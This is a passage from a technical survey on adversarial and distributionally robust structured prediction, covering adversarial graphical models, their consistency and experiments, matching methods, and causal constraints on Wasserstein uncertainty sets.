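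Consistency can fail with more labels. *Adversarial Sequence Tagging* (Li, Asif and colleagues, 2016) gives a counterexample much like the earlier one for the Crammer–Singer loss. With two positions and three possible labels at each, the sequence 11 has probability 0.4, and 22 and 33 have 0.3 each. The expected hinge loss is again lowest when all three sequences tie, although predicting 11 gives the fewest expected errors.

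### Two labels and one edge

A simple example with two yes-or-no labels and no inputs shows how an edge affects the uncertainty set. Suppose the training data fix $P(y_1 = 1) = 0.9$ and the designer measures nothing that involves the second label. The adversary then sets $P(y_2 = 1) = 0.5$, so the learner is wrong about the second label half the time.

Now add an edge feature that equals 1 when the labels agree, with an average of 0.95. Write $q_{10}$ for the probability that $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 0$, and $q_{01}$ for the reverse. The constraints require $q_{10} + q_{01} = 0.05$, and

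$$P(y_2 = 1) = 0.9 - q_{10} + q_{01},$$

so this probability lies between 0.85 and 0.95. The learner answers 1 for both labels. The adversary does the most damage at 0.85, where the learner's error on the second label is 15%. The table shows other rates of agreement.

| Labels agree | Range of $P(y_2 = 1)$ | Worst-case error on the second label |
|---|---|---|
| No edge constraint | 0 to 1 | 50% |
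| 60% of the time | 0.50 to 0.70 | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 0.70 to 0.90 | 30% |
| 95% of the time | 0.85 to 0.95 | 15% |
| 5% of the time | 0.05 to 0.15 | 15% |

A weak link does not reduce the worst-case error, and labels that almost always differ are as informative as labels that almost always agree.

A designer with labelled data could measure the average of the second label directly. Edges help more when the input predicts some of the labels poorly, as with a blurred image in a film. But an edge constraint fixes only an average over all inputs. If 5% of all pairs disagree and a tenth of all pairs contain a blurred image, the adversary can put all the disagreements in the blurred pairs, so that half of them disagree. A separate agreement feature for blurred pairs would prevent this.

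Edge probabilities also limit how unlikely a whole labelling can be. *Robust Conditional Probabilities* (2017) uses a closed formula for the smallest possible probability of a labelling when the data fix the pairwise probabilities along a tree. For a chain of three labels, this minimum is $P(y_1, y_2) + P(y_2, y_3) - P(y_2)$, or zero if that is negative. If each neighbouring pair equals (1, 1) with probability 0.85 and the middle label is 1 with probability 0.9, all three labels are 1 with probability at least 0.80.

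### The minimax problem on a graph

Fathony and colleagues call their method *adversarial graphical models* (AGM). The learner picks label probabilities $p(\hat y \mid x)$ and the adversary picks $q(\check y \mid x)$:

$$\min_p \max_q \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \text{loss}(\hat y_i, \check y_i)\Big].$$

Every node feature $\phi(x, \check y_i)$ and every edge feature $\phi(x, \check y_i, \check y_j)$ must have the same average under $q$ as in the training data. The total loss must be *additive*, meaning that it is a sum of one loss per label. Examples include Hamming loss, the distance between ordered categories, and any table of losses for mistaking one label for another.

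The method is practical because it does not need the full distributions $p$ and $q$. The expected loss at node $i$ depends only on the two players' probabilities for that node, called *node marginals*. Each feature involves one node or one edge, so the constraints depend only on the adversary's node marginals and its joint probabilities for pairs of nodes joined by an edge, called *edge marginals*. For the 20-word sentence with nine roles and a tree of 19 edges, the learner needs $20 \times 9 = 180$ numbers and the adversary needs $19 \times 81 = 1{,}539$.

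As in the single-label case, Lagrange multipliers absorb the constraints and the game splits into one game per training example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_q \min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\Big[\sum_i \text{loss}(\hat y_i, \check y_i) + \Psi(x, \check y)\Big] - \Psi(x, y)\right].$$

The outer average is over the training data, and the multipliers are the weights in $\Psi$.

In the two-label example, the optimal weights are 2 points for $y_1 = 1$ and 1 point for agreement. The adversary maximizes the sum of the learner's expected errors and its own expected score. If it always plays (1, 1), it scores 3 and causes no errors. If it mixes (1, 1) and (0, 0) equally, its average score is 2 and the learner makes one error on average. Both sums are 3, and no other choice gives more. The average score in the training data is $2 \times 0.9 + 0.95 = 2.75$. Subtracting this from 3 gives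 a worst-case expected number of errors of 0.25, with 0.10 on the first label and 0.15 on the second.

### One small problem per label

If the graph is a tree, choosing one node as the root gives every other node a parent. The adversary has one table of edge marginals for each pair of a node and its parent. Tables that share a node must give the same marginal for it, and this is the only constraint linking the tables.

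Fathony and colleagues replace the requirement that the two tables agree with a Lagrange multiplier $u_i(a)$ for each label $a$ of node $i$'s parent. The multiplier is subtracted from the score in node $i$'s problem and added to it in the parent's problem, so the two terms cancel when the tables agree. If the tables disagree, the adversary can gain from the mismatch, and the algorithm adjusts the multipliers until this gain disappears.

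For fixed prices, the adversary can treat each node separately. For every label $b$ of node $i$, it first finds the most profitable label of the parent:

$$s_i(b) = \max_a \Big[ B_i(a, b) + b_i(b) - u_i(a) + \sum_{k} u_k(b) \Big].$$

Here $B_i$ is the edge score, $b_i$ the node score, and the sum runs over the children $k$ of node $i$. It then solves

$$\max_{q_i} \Big[ \sum_b q_i(b)\, s_i(b) + \min_{\hat y_i} \sum_b q_i(b)\, \text{loss}(\hat y_i, b) \Big].$$

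This is the single-label game described earlier. For the zero-one loss, the computer can again sort the labels by score and add them one at a time. Other losses may require solving a linear program.

In the two-label example, let the first label be the root, and start with all the Lagrange multipliers at zero. The first label's scores are 2 and 0, so the adversary always sets that label to 1, for a value of 2. The second label's scores are both 1, because either value can agree with some value of the first label. The adversary mixes them equally, for a value of 1.5. The total of 3.5 is too high, because the first label is 0 half the time in the second table but always 1 in the first. A multiplier of −1 on $y_1 = 1$ fixes this. The first label's scores become 1 and 0, for a value of 1, and the second label's become 2 and 1, for a value of 2. The total is then 3, as in the joint problem.

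To get the edge marginals, the algorithm finds the table with the highest average edge score among those whose row and column totals match the node marginals. This is an optimal transport problem that minimizes the average negative edge score. If two connected labels take the value 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.85, the solution puts 0.85 on (1, 1), 0.10 on (0, 0) and 0.05 on (1, 0), so the labels agree 95% of the time, as required.

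Training raises the weight of a feature that is more common in the data than in the adversary's tables, and lowers the weight of one that is less common.

Fathony and colleagues offer two ways to predict. The first solves the game for the learner's optimal strategy, which may be random. The second takes the labelling with the highest score $\Psi$, as an SSVM does, and needs only one pass over the tree. Both give (1, 1) in the two-label example, but the worst-case value applies to the first method and may not hold for the second.

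### Trees, cycles and treewidth

For a tree with $n$ nodes and $k$ possible labels per node, one training step with the zero-one loss takes time of order

$$n\,l\,k \log k + n\,k^2,$$

where $l$ is the number of rounds of price adjustment. CRFs and SSVMs need $n k^2$. Fathony and colleagues report that $l$ is usually small. The second term relies on the speed they expect in practice from the Sinkhorn method, a fast solver for transport problems.

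When the graph has a cycle, edge tables can agree on every shared node without fitting any joint distribution. Suppose three binary labels form a triangle, and in each edge table the two labels always differ and each is 1 half the time. The tables agree on every node, but no joint distribution fits all three because at least two of any three binary labels must be equal.

The standard solution is to group the nodes into overlapping clusters and arrange the clusters in a tree. Every edge of the graph must lie inside some cluster, and the clusters that contain any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The *treewidth* $w$ is one less than the size of the largest cluster, in the arrangement that makes that cluster as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1, a cycle has treewidth 2, and a 10-by-10 grid of pixels has treewidth 10.

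The time per training step becomes $n\,l\,w\,k^{w+1} \log k + n\,k^{2(w+1)}$, where $n$ is now the number of clusters. With three possible labels, the factor $k^{2(w+1)}$ is 729 for a cycle and about $3 \times 10^{10}$ for the grid. CRFs and SSVMs also become exponentially slower as treewidth grows. Fathony and colleagues say that graphs with high treewidth may need approximations, which they leave for later work.

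### How much does consistency count for?

AGM is Fisher consistent for every additive loss. Given the true distribution and unlimited features, the constraints force the adversary's node and edge marginals to equal the true ones for every input. An additive loss depends only on the node marginals, so the adversary cannot change the expected loss of any prediction, and the learner's best response is the Bayes-optimal prediction.

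The argument holds even if the graph omits real dependences or has no edges at all, so a separate consistent classifier for each label would also give the Bayes-optimal predictions. The reason to include edges is that they may help when data and features are limited, a setting the theorem does not cover.

Consistency is an advantage of AGM over SSVMs, but other methods are consistent too. CRFs are consistent when their features are rich enough. *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) proves consistency for a similar max-min loss, crediting earlier work by Fathony and colleagues for the single-label case, and gives an error bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples. The method in *A General Framework for Consistent Structured Prediction with Implicit Loss Embeddings* (2020) needs no adversary. It represents each labelling as a vector,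 learns the average vector for each input by least squares, and chooses the output with the lowest loss against that average.

### Facial expressions and semantic roles

Fathony and colleagues compared AGM with a CRF and an SSVM on two tasks. The first was to label the intensity of an emotion in each image of a film as neutral, increasing or apex. They randomly split 167 sequences from 100 people into 120 for training and 47 for testing, repeated this 20 times, and tuned the regularisation on the first split only. They used three losses for each image: zero-one, the absolute difference between levels, and the squared difference. Each loss also had a weighted version, in which later images in the sequence count more. Each cell shows the average test loss for the plain version, then the weighted one.

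| Loss | AGM | CRF | SSVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.37 / 0.29 |
| Absolute | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.29 |
| Squared | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.33 |
| **Average of all six** | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

AGM's advantage over the CRF comes almost entirely from the weighted losses; on the plain zero-one loss, the CRF was significantly better. Weighting an image does not change which label is best for it, so a trained CRF predicts the same labels with or without the weights. Training can focus AGM and the SSVM on the later images. The significance tests compare heavily overlapping splits of the same 167 sequences, so small differences are less certain than the tests suggest.

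The second task was to label the phrases of a sentence by their role in relation to a verb, such as who acts and who is acted on. The graph was a pruned syntax tree, and Fathony and colleagues reduced the 36 roles in the CoNLL 2005 data to nine classes. They put the classes in a random order and based the loss for each confusion on the distance between the two classes, so the losses do not reflect any real user's priorities. The average loss was 0.14 for both AGM and the SSVM, and 0.19 for the CRF. Including the loss in training clearly helped, but consistency brought no visible gain over the SSVM.

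Both experiments measure how well the methods learn from limited data. Neither changes the test distribution, so they do not test whether the methods withstand a shift. The method's adversary may only relabel the training inputs, and Fathony and colleagues state that they impose no robustness to the inputs. A model trained on well-lit faces therefore has no guarantee for faces in the dark.

NeurIPS published three reviews of the paper by Fathony and colleagues. The most critical reviewer objected that the experiments covered only two tasks, both with low treewidth, lacked a significance test for the second, and showed no advantage over competing methods. The complaint that low treewidth favours AGM is the weakest objection, since CRFs and SSVMs need it too. This reviewer rated the significance of the work as poor but viewed the paper more favourably after the response. Another reviewer found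 the approach novel and highly interesting but hard to follow, and asked for a simple example. The third suggested testing whether consistency matters in practice by measuring the gap between AGM and the SSVM at different training set sizes. This would have been the most informative test, but the published experiments do not include it.

### Earlier methods for sequences and graph cuts

AGM generalises a method for chains that Li and colleagues published in 2016. Their solver, the *double oracle*, starts with a few labellings for each player and solves the game restricted to those. It then repeatedly adds each player's best reply to the other's current strategy and solves the larger game, until neither player can improve. The Viterbi algorithm, which finds the highest-scoring path along a chain, computes the adversary's best reply. The learner's best reply is the adversary's most probable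 label at each position. The final game is usually small, but nobody has proved that the number of rounds is polynomial. AGM avoids this problem by working with marginals.

They compared the method with a CRF and an SSVM on identifying activities recorded by smartphones, identifying the activities of a baboon troop wearing sensor collars, and dividing internet FAQs into questions and answers. The table shows the share of labels each method got right.

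| Data set | CRF | SSVM | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity | 97.12% | 97.03% | 97.19% |
| Baboons, trained on day 1 | 75.63% | 75.63% | 77.30% |
| Baboons, trained on day 2 | 68.66% | 63.65% | 69.22% |
| FAQ segmentation | 87.62% | 94.23% | 94.42% |

The adversarial method was the most accurate each time, though on human activity its lead over the CRF was only about 2 of 3,162 labels. The baboon tests are the closest to a change in conditions because their training and test data come from different days. In those tests, the method led the CRF by about 12 labels of 718 in one direction and 4 in the other, and Li and colleagues report no significance test.

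The FAQ result also shows that a method can have a much higher surrogate loss than another and still have a lower error rate. The adversarial method made fewer mistakes than the SSVM on the test data, even though its total hinge loss was 35,291 and the SSVM's was 2,816.

*ARC* (Behpour, Xing and Ziebart, 2018) handles some graphs with high treewidth when the labels are binary and linked labels tend to be equal. The adversary may make linked labels agree more than in the training data but not less. Finding its best reply is then a *minimum cut* problem, which means splitting the nodes into two groups, one for each label, so that the total weight of the edges between them is as small as possible. Fast algorithms exist for this even when every node is linked to every other.

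Behpour and colleagues tested the method on four data sets where the learner labels all the test examples jointly, with edges between similar examples. The hinge loss and the game value are both meant to be upper bounds on the error rate.

| Data set | SSVM: hinge loss | SSVM: error | ARC: game value | ARC: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.22 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Breast cancer | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
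| Gisette | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Spect | 1.28 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

All four hinge losses exceed 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, and two exceed 1, the error rate of a classifier that is always wrong. The game values, by contrast, are low enough to be informative. ARC needed 8 to 17 minimum cuts to make its predictions, while the SSVM needs one. On nine other tasks with up to 202 labels per example, ARC's average error was 0.113, compared with 0.127 for the best of three other methods, none of which was an SSVM.

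### Matchings and trees as outputs

Some outputs must satisfy a rule as a whole, as in tracking, where each object in one video frame corresponds to exactly one object in the next. *Efficient and Consistent Adversarial Bipartite Matching* (Fathony, Behpour and colleagues, 2018) applies the adversarial approach to such one-to-one matchings. A CRF has to sum over all matchings, which is intractable in general and impractical even for 20 items. An SSVM is fast but inconsistent, as a counterexample with the same probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 shows.

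The adversarial game again depends only on marginals, which here are the probabilities that item $i$ is matched with item $j$. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that the possible tables of such probabilities are exactly the non-negative tables in which every row and column sums to 1. For 20 items, a table of 400 numbers therefore replaces a distribution over $20!$ (about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$) matchings. Every item constrains every other, so a treewidth algorithm would be infeasible. This method works because a short list of constraints describes the set of possible marginals exactly.

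Matching objects across three frames at once has no such description, and finding the best match is NP-hard. *Adversarial Learning for 3D Matching* (Xing and Ziebart, 2020) therefore uses approximations and compares the result with margin-based methods on a tracking task. Losses that are not sums over labels also need separate treatment. *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017) covers one such loss, the alignment error rate, which scores how well a system pairs the words of a sentence with those of its translation. The paper computes the players' best replies as matchings.

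Dependency parsing finds the word that each word in a sentence depends on, so its output is a tree. *Moment Distributionally Robust Tree Structured Prediction* (Li, Saeed and colleagues, 2022) lets the adversary's feature averages differ from the measured ones by a limited amount. As with the tolerances for single labels, this adds a penalty on the size of the weights, so the regularisation follows from an explicit assumption about how inaccurate the averages may be. The adversary must still keep the training sentences and may change only their parses.

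## How can the uncertainty set respect dependence and causation among the variables?

A Wasserstein ball limits only how far the adversary can move the distribution, so the adversary may change one variable without changing the others that normally vary with it. For example, it can add twenty years to a job applicant's age without adding any work experience. A model that guards against such data may lose accuracy on real data for no benefit. One remedy is to exclude from the uncertainty set any distribution that violates known relations among the variables.

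Suppose $X_1$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$X_2 = 2X_1 + U,$$

where the noise $U$ is also −1 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of $X_1$. The nominal distribution then has four equally likely points: (−1, −3), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, 3). Let the cost of a move be the change in $X_1$ plus the change in $X_2$, both without sign. If the adversary raises $X_1$ by 0.1 at the two points where $U = 1$, the average cost is 0.05. But $X_1$ now reveals the noise exactly, although it takes its value before the noise arises. The real process cannot produce such data, yet an ordinary ball of radius 0.05 contains them.

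The opposite move can be just as small. In *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows*, Visentin and Cheridito (2025) consider an input that is $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ and a label that equals its sign. Moving both inputs to 0 shifts each by only $\varepsilon$, but the lowest achievable mean squared error jumps from 0 to 1. The error could be 0 before the move only because a very steep model can separate the two inputs. A fixed model whose output varies slowly with the input has nearly the same error before and after the move.

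### Independent components

The simplest structure is independence. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that the data consist of $n$ independent components, such as the disturbances that act on separate robots. They put a small Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution $\hat P_k$ of each component and combine one distribution from each ball:

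$$\mathcal{Q} = \{Q_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes Q_n : W(\hat P_k, Q_k) \le \varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k\}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the components are independent. The centre of this *Wasserstein hyperrectangle* has a point for every combination of observed values, so six samples of each of two components give 36 points. If each ball contains the true distribution of its component with probability $1 - \beta_k$, the probability that the hyperrectangle contains the true joint distribution is the product of these probabilities, which is 95.1% for ten balls at 99.5% each.

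The radius now shrinks at a rate set by the largest component, $N^{-1/d_{\max}}$ for $N$ samples, instead of $N^{-1/d}$ for all $d$ dimensions together. The proof requires bounded data and, at order 1, components with at least three dimensions. If ten robots each have a three-dimensional disturbance, the disturbances have 30 dimensions in total. Halving the radius then takes 8 times as much data for the hyperrectangle, compared with $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as much for an ordinary ball.

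The hyperrectangle is not convex, because a mixture of two distributions with independent components usually has dependent components. Chaouach and colleagues derive a dual for losses that are a sum, or a non-negative product, of one function per component. For other losses, they offer a convex alternative in which a single transport plan has a separate budget for each component. This set allows some dependence but shrinks at the same rate as the hyperrectangle.

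Independence is too strong an assumption for most prediction tasks. If the label is one of the independent components, the inputs carry no information about it. In the two-variable example, the centre of the hyperrectangle would include the point (1, −3), which never occurs, and the set would exclude the true distribution at every radius.

### Time order and causal graphs

*Adapted transport*, developed for processes that unfold over time, allows dependence but forbids the adversary to look ahead. A variable's new value may depend only on the original values up to that point, earlier new values, and fresh randomness. The adversary therefore cannot use later noise to choose $X_1$.

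A causal graph can exclude more. In a *structural causal model*, each variable is a function of its parents in the graph and its own independent noise. Cheridito and Eckstein (2023), in *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models*, define *G-causal transport* for a graph $G$ by the rule

$$X_i' = g_i\left(X_i,\, X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\, X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}',\, V_i\right),$$

where primes mark new values, $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ denotes the parents of variable $i$, and $V_i$ is fresh randomness. For their distance, the rule must also hold in the reverse direction, from the new data to the old. This second condition blocks the cheap merging of $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. The reverse plan would have to split the input 0 without looking at the label, so the distance is $1 + \varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

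With two variables and an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$, adapted and G-causal transport coincide. They differ when the graph lacks an arrow that the time order would allow. In the earlier example, darkness causes both headlights and grain in photographs. If the order is darkness, headlights, grain, an adapted adversary can choose to add grain only to the night images with headlights on. A G-causal adversary cannot, because the graph has no arrow from headlights to grain.

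Cheridito and Eckstein illustrate the difference with the *average treatment effect*, the average change in an outcome that a treatment causes. In their example, half the people are rich, with wealth recorded as $\varepsilon$, and half are poor, with wealth recorded as 0. Among the rich, 90% drink wine and 90% are healthy, while among the poor both figures are 10%. Wine makes no difference to health among people of equal wealth, so its effect is 0. Now suppose the adversary changes every $\varepsilon$ to 0, at an ordinary cost of $\varepsilon/2$. Analysts can no longer adjust for wealth, and they see that 82% of wine drinkers and 18% of the others are healthy, an apparent effect of 0.64.

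The treatment effects under two distributions differ by at most a constant times the G-causal distance between them. This result requires a bounded outcome, and everyone's probability of treatment must lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$ for some positive $\delta$. The constant grows at least as fast as $1/\delta^2$ as $\delta$ shrinks, so the bound is weak if some people almost always receive the treatment.

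Visentin and Cheridito prove a similar result for predicting a variable from its parents. The lowest achievable loss varies continuously with the G-causal distance if the loss is convex in the prediction and does not change too steeply with the data. However, the G-causal distance can violate the triangle inequality, so a designer cannot set the radius by adding the distance due to sampling error to the distance due to a later shift.

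### The same equations with different noise

A G-causal set preserves the arrows of the graph but not the strength of the relations. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, point out that an effect that is weak in the nominal distribution can become strong in other distributions in the set, so they fix the equations too. Their main case is a model with additive noise, $X_i = f_i(X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}) + U_i$, where subtracting $f_i(X_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$ from $X_i$ recovers the noise.

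In their *structural causal* set, every distribution must come from the same equations with independent noises, and the transport plan must move each noise separately. In the two-variable example, the adversary may change the distributions of $X_1$ and $U$, but $X_2 - 2X_1$ must remain independent of $X_1$.

The table shows the smallest radius at which each set contains a given change to the example. All columns use the same cost as before.

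| Change | Ordinary | Adapted or G-causal | Structural causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $X_1$ by 0.1 and $X_2$ by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Raise $X_2$ by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Raise $X_1$ by 0.1 and leave $X_2$ alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change the slope from 2 to 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | never |
| Raise $X_1$ by 0.1 only where $U = 1$ | 0.05 | 1.05 | never |

The last row is the implausible move from the start of this section. The G-causal adversary can still reach that distribution, but only at a high cost, 1 on average, because it must choose $X_1$ blindly and then change $X_2$ to match. The structural causal set excludes the distribution.

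The equations allow the third row, where $X_1$ rises and $X_2$ does not follow, because the same data would arise if $X_1$ rose by 0.1 and the noise in $X_2$ fell by 0.2. Ehyaei and colleagues give this change a higher cost by measuring cost in the noises. Raising $X_1$ alone then has a cost of $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, because both noises change. If $X_2$ is allowed to follow, the cost is only 0.1, because only the noise in $X_1$ changes.

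With this cost, at order 1, the structural causal distance is the sum of the ordinary Wasserstein distances for the separate noises. The set therefore resembles the hyperrectangle of Chaouach and colleagues, but is applied to the noises, which are more plausibly independent than the variables. For one-dimensional noises and order 1, the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, regardless of the number of variables. The proof assumes bounded data, correct equations and no hidden common causes.

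### A softer constraint and its algorithm

The requirement to move each noise separately makes the distance hard to compute. Ehyaei and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\otimes).$$

Here $\pi$ is any transport plan, $c$ is the cost, and $\pi_\otimes$ is the plan that moves each noise as $\pi$ does but independently of the others. As $\lambda$ grows, the result approaches the structural causal distance. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, it approaches the ordinary one. The algorithm has four steps:

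1. Estimate the equations and use them to recover the noises.
2. List the costs of moving between all combinations of noise values.
3. The penalty is a difference of two convex functions. Replace the second function with a linear approximation at the current plan, which makes the problem convex.
4. Solve the convex problem with the Sinkhorn method, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the plan stops changing.

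With two variables and 100 samples from each distribution, the list in step 2 has $100^4$, or 100 million, entries. A third variable raises this to $10^{12}$.

The algorithm computes a distance between two given distributions but does not train a model. Training would need a dual formula like the one for the ordinary Wasserstein ball. Ehyaei and colleagues leave this and tests on real data to future work.

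Their experiment compares the sizes of the two sets on a simulated model in which education equals $\alpha$ times age plus noise, with both variables standardised. They generated 10,000 distributions from the structural causal set and 10,000 from the G-causal set, and recorded the highest expected value of each of several functions of age and education in each set. The table shows the percentage by which the G-causal maximum exceeded the structural causal maximum.

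| Function of age $x$ and education $y$ | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x-y)^2$ | 5.54 | 12.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| $x^2+y^2$ | 2.46 | 5.15 | 7.53 | 11.2 |
| $(x+y)^2$ | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.86 |

The gain from fixing the equations thus depends heavily on the loss, and is largest for $(x-y)^2$, which rises as the gap between age and education grows. The numbers come from random search because no direct method exists for computing the G-causal distance, so the true maxima may be higher. A lower worst-case value shows only that the set is smaller, which is an advantage if the excluded distributions are impossible.

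### Letting some mechanisms change

Fixed equations are a poor assumption when the relationships between variables can change. A new law can alter how employers set wages, and a new camera can alter how darkness affects image grain. An alternative is to specify which *mechanisms* (the conditional distributions of each variable given its parents) may change, and hold the others fixed.

Visentin and Cheridito fix only the mechanism that generates the target variable. The other variables may follow any distribution, as long as the target's parents stay within the range of values seen in training. Over this set, the best model that uses only the parents is optimal in the worst case among all models. The proof considers distributions in which all the other variables are independent of the target and its parents, so a model that uses those other variables can do no better than one that ignores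 them. Ordinary regression on the parents therefore gives the solution without minimax training.

A model protected in this way ignores useful information. Let $X_2 = 2X_1 + U$ again, now with normal noise of variance 1, and let $X_3$ be a sensor reading that equals $X_2$ plus normal noise of variance 0.25. Predicting $X_2$ from its parent $X_1$ gives a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both variables is $0.2 \times 2X_1 + 0.8\,X_3$, with an error of 0.2. If the sensor later reads too high by $b$, the error becomes $0.2 + 0.64\,b^2$. Using both variables still gives a lower error than using $X_1$ alone until $b$ exceeds about 1.1, but at $b = 2$ the error is 2.76.

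Experiments by Visentin and Cheridito show the same trade-off. They generated random linear models with ten variables, two of them targets, and changed the mechanism of one randomly chosen non-target variable at a time. Ordinary regression was more accurate when the changes were small. As the changes grew, its worst-case error rose rapidly, while regression on the parents remained stable. The median error of ordinary regression hardly rose even under large changes, and they accept that ordinary regression can be close to optimal when shifts are mild. The experiments changed only mechanisms that the theorem allows to change, and regression on the parents used the true graph.

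Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues published in 2021, offers a compromise by limiting the strength of the shift. It needs an observed *anchor*, a variable such as location or season that influences the system from outside. Let $R$ be the prediction error of a linear model, and $R_A$ the part of it that a linear function of the anchor can predict. The method minimises

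$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - R_A)^2\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_A^2\right].$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. In a linear causal model, the objective at a larger $\gamma$ is the worst-case mean squared error over shifts that act like the anchor but up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strongly. Suppose the anchor is the season, and the prediction error averages 0.5 in summer and −0.5 in winter, with a variance of 1 within each season. The ordinary mean squared error is 1.25. With $\gamma = 4$ the objective is 2, which is the mean squared error if the seasonal effect doubles. The method does not protect against shifts in directions that the anchor never affected.

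Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, test an existing model against changes in named mechanisms. The user chooses which mechanisms may change, describes each change with a few parameters, and limits its size. For small shifts, a quadratic approximation estimates the resulting loss from the training distribution, so finding the worst parameters becomes a quadratic problem that can be solved efficiently. The result is a specific shift, which an expert can judge as plausible or not.

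### Estimating the error without labels

Conditional independence can also help after a shift has happened. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, use it to estimate a model's error on new, unlabelled data. They assume that the input has three parts that remain independent given the label after the shift, but otherwise let the relation between inputs and labels change freely.

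A simplified case shows why this is possible. Three detectors use separate sensors to decide whether a pedestrian is present. Half the scenes contain one, each detector is equally accurate with and without a pedestrian, and their mistakes are independent given the label. Code the answers as 1 and −1, and let $a_i$ be twice the accuracy of detector $i$ minus 1. The average product of two detectors' answers is then $a_i a_j$, which anyone can measure without labels. Writing $m_{ij}$ for this average,

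$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}}.$$

If the detectors agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the scenes, the averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives $a_1 = 0.8$, so the first detector is right 90% of the time. The same agreement rates would arise if it were right 10% of the time, so the method also needs an assumption, such as that the detectors do better than guessing. Steinhardt and Liang extend the idea to more labels and to losses such as the log loss by comparing averages of several quantities, a technique called the method of moments.

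The estimate fails if the detectors share a source of error. Suppose all three are always right by day and guess independently at night, and half the scenes are at night. Each detector is right 75% of the time, but every average product is 0.5, so the formula gives $a_1 = 0.71$ and an accuracy of 85%. The mistakes are independent given the label and the time of day, but not given the label alone.

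### What a wrong graph does

The methods in this section work by excluding distributions from the uncertainty set, so a wrong graph can exclude the true distribution. In the two-variable example, suppose the designer leaves out the arrow and treats $X_1$ and $X_2$ as independent. At radius zero, the worst-case mean squared error is then 9 for predicting $X_2$ as either $2X_1$ or $-2X_1$, while the true errors are 1 and 17. The worst-case risk is no longer an upper bound on the true risk, and it is the same for the best slope and its negative.

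An unnecessary arrow does less harm in a G-causal set. Cheridito and Eckstein prove that adding arrows can only enlarge the ball, so the true distribution stays inside if it was there before. The worst-case risk may rise, however. With arrows in both directions between every pair of variables, the set becomes an ordinary Wasserstein ball. A designer who is unsure whether an arrow can be left out can therefore include it and accept a more cautious model.

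Errors in the equations are a separate problem. Cheridito and Eckstein show that if two models share a graph and the equations of one vary smoothly, their G-causal distance is at most a constant times the differences between their equations and noises. Suppose the true slope in the example is 2 and the designer estimates 2.1. The two distributions are then 0.1 apart, so a G-causal ball of radius 0.1 around the estimated model contains the true one. The structural causal set is the most informative set but the least tolerant of small errors. With slope 2.1, it excludes the true distribution at every radius, because $X_2 - 2.1X_1$ depends on $X_1$ under the true distribution.

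The penalised version is less strict, since in this example it assigns a finite penalty to breaking the equations. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that its distances converge to the correct ones as the estimated equations approach the true ones. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem does not give the number of samples needed for a given accuracy, and it does not cover the case where the graph is wrong.

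Few studies measure misspecification. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, study maps from a detailed causal model to a coarser one, for example from neurons to brain regions. These maps should preserve the effects of interventions. They put Wasserstein balls around the noise distributions of both models, hold the equations fixed, and minimise the worst-case mismatch between the models. They report that their method outperforms earlier ones when the noise changes and when the structure of the models is misspecified. This is encouraging, but they measure mismatch between causal models, not prediction error, and performing better in experiments does not restore a guarantee lost to misspecification.

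A reversed arrow is especially dangerous for methods that rely on a stable mechanism. If the designer of the sensor example believes that $X_3$ causes $X_2$, the theorem of Visentin and Cheridito seems to support using both $X_1$ and $X_3$. The designer then expects an error of 0.2 under any shift in the inputs, but the error is 2.76 when the sensor reads 2 too high. Observational training data alone cannot rule out this graph if it also has an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_3$, because an acyclic graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any distribution.

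## What if the structure must be learned from the uncertain data?

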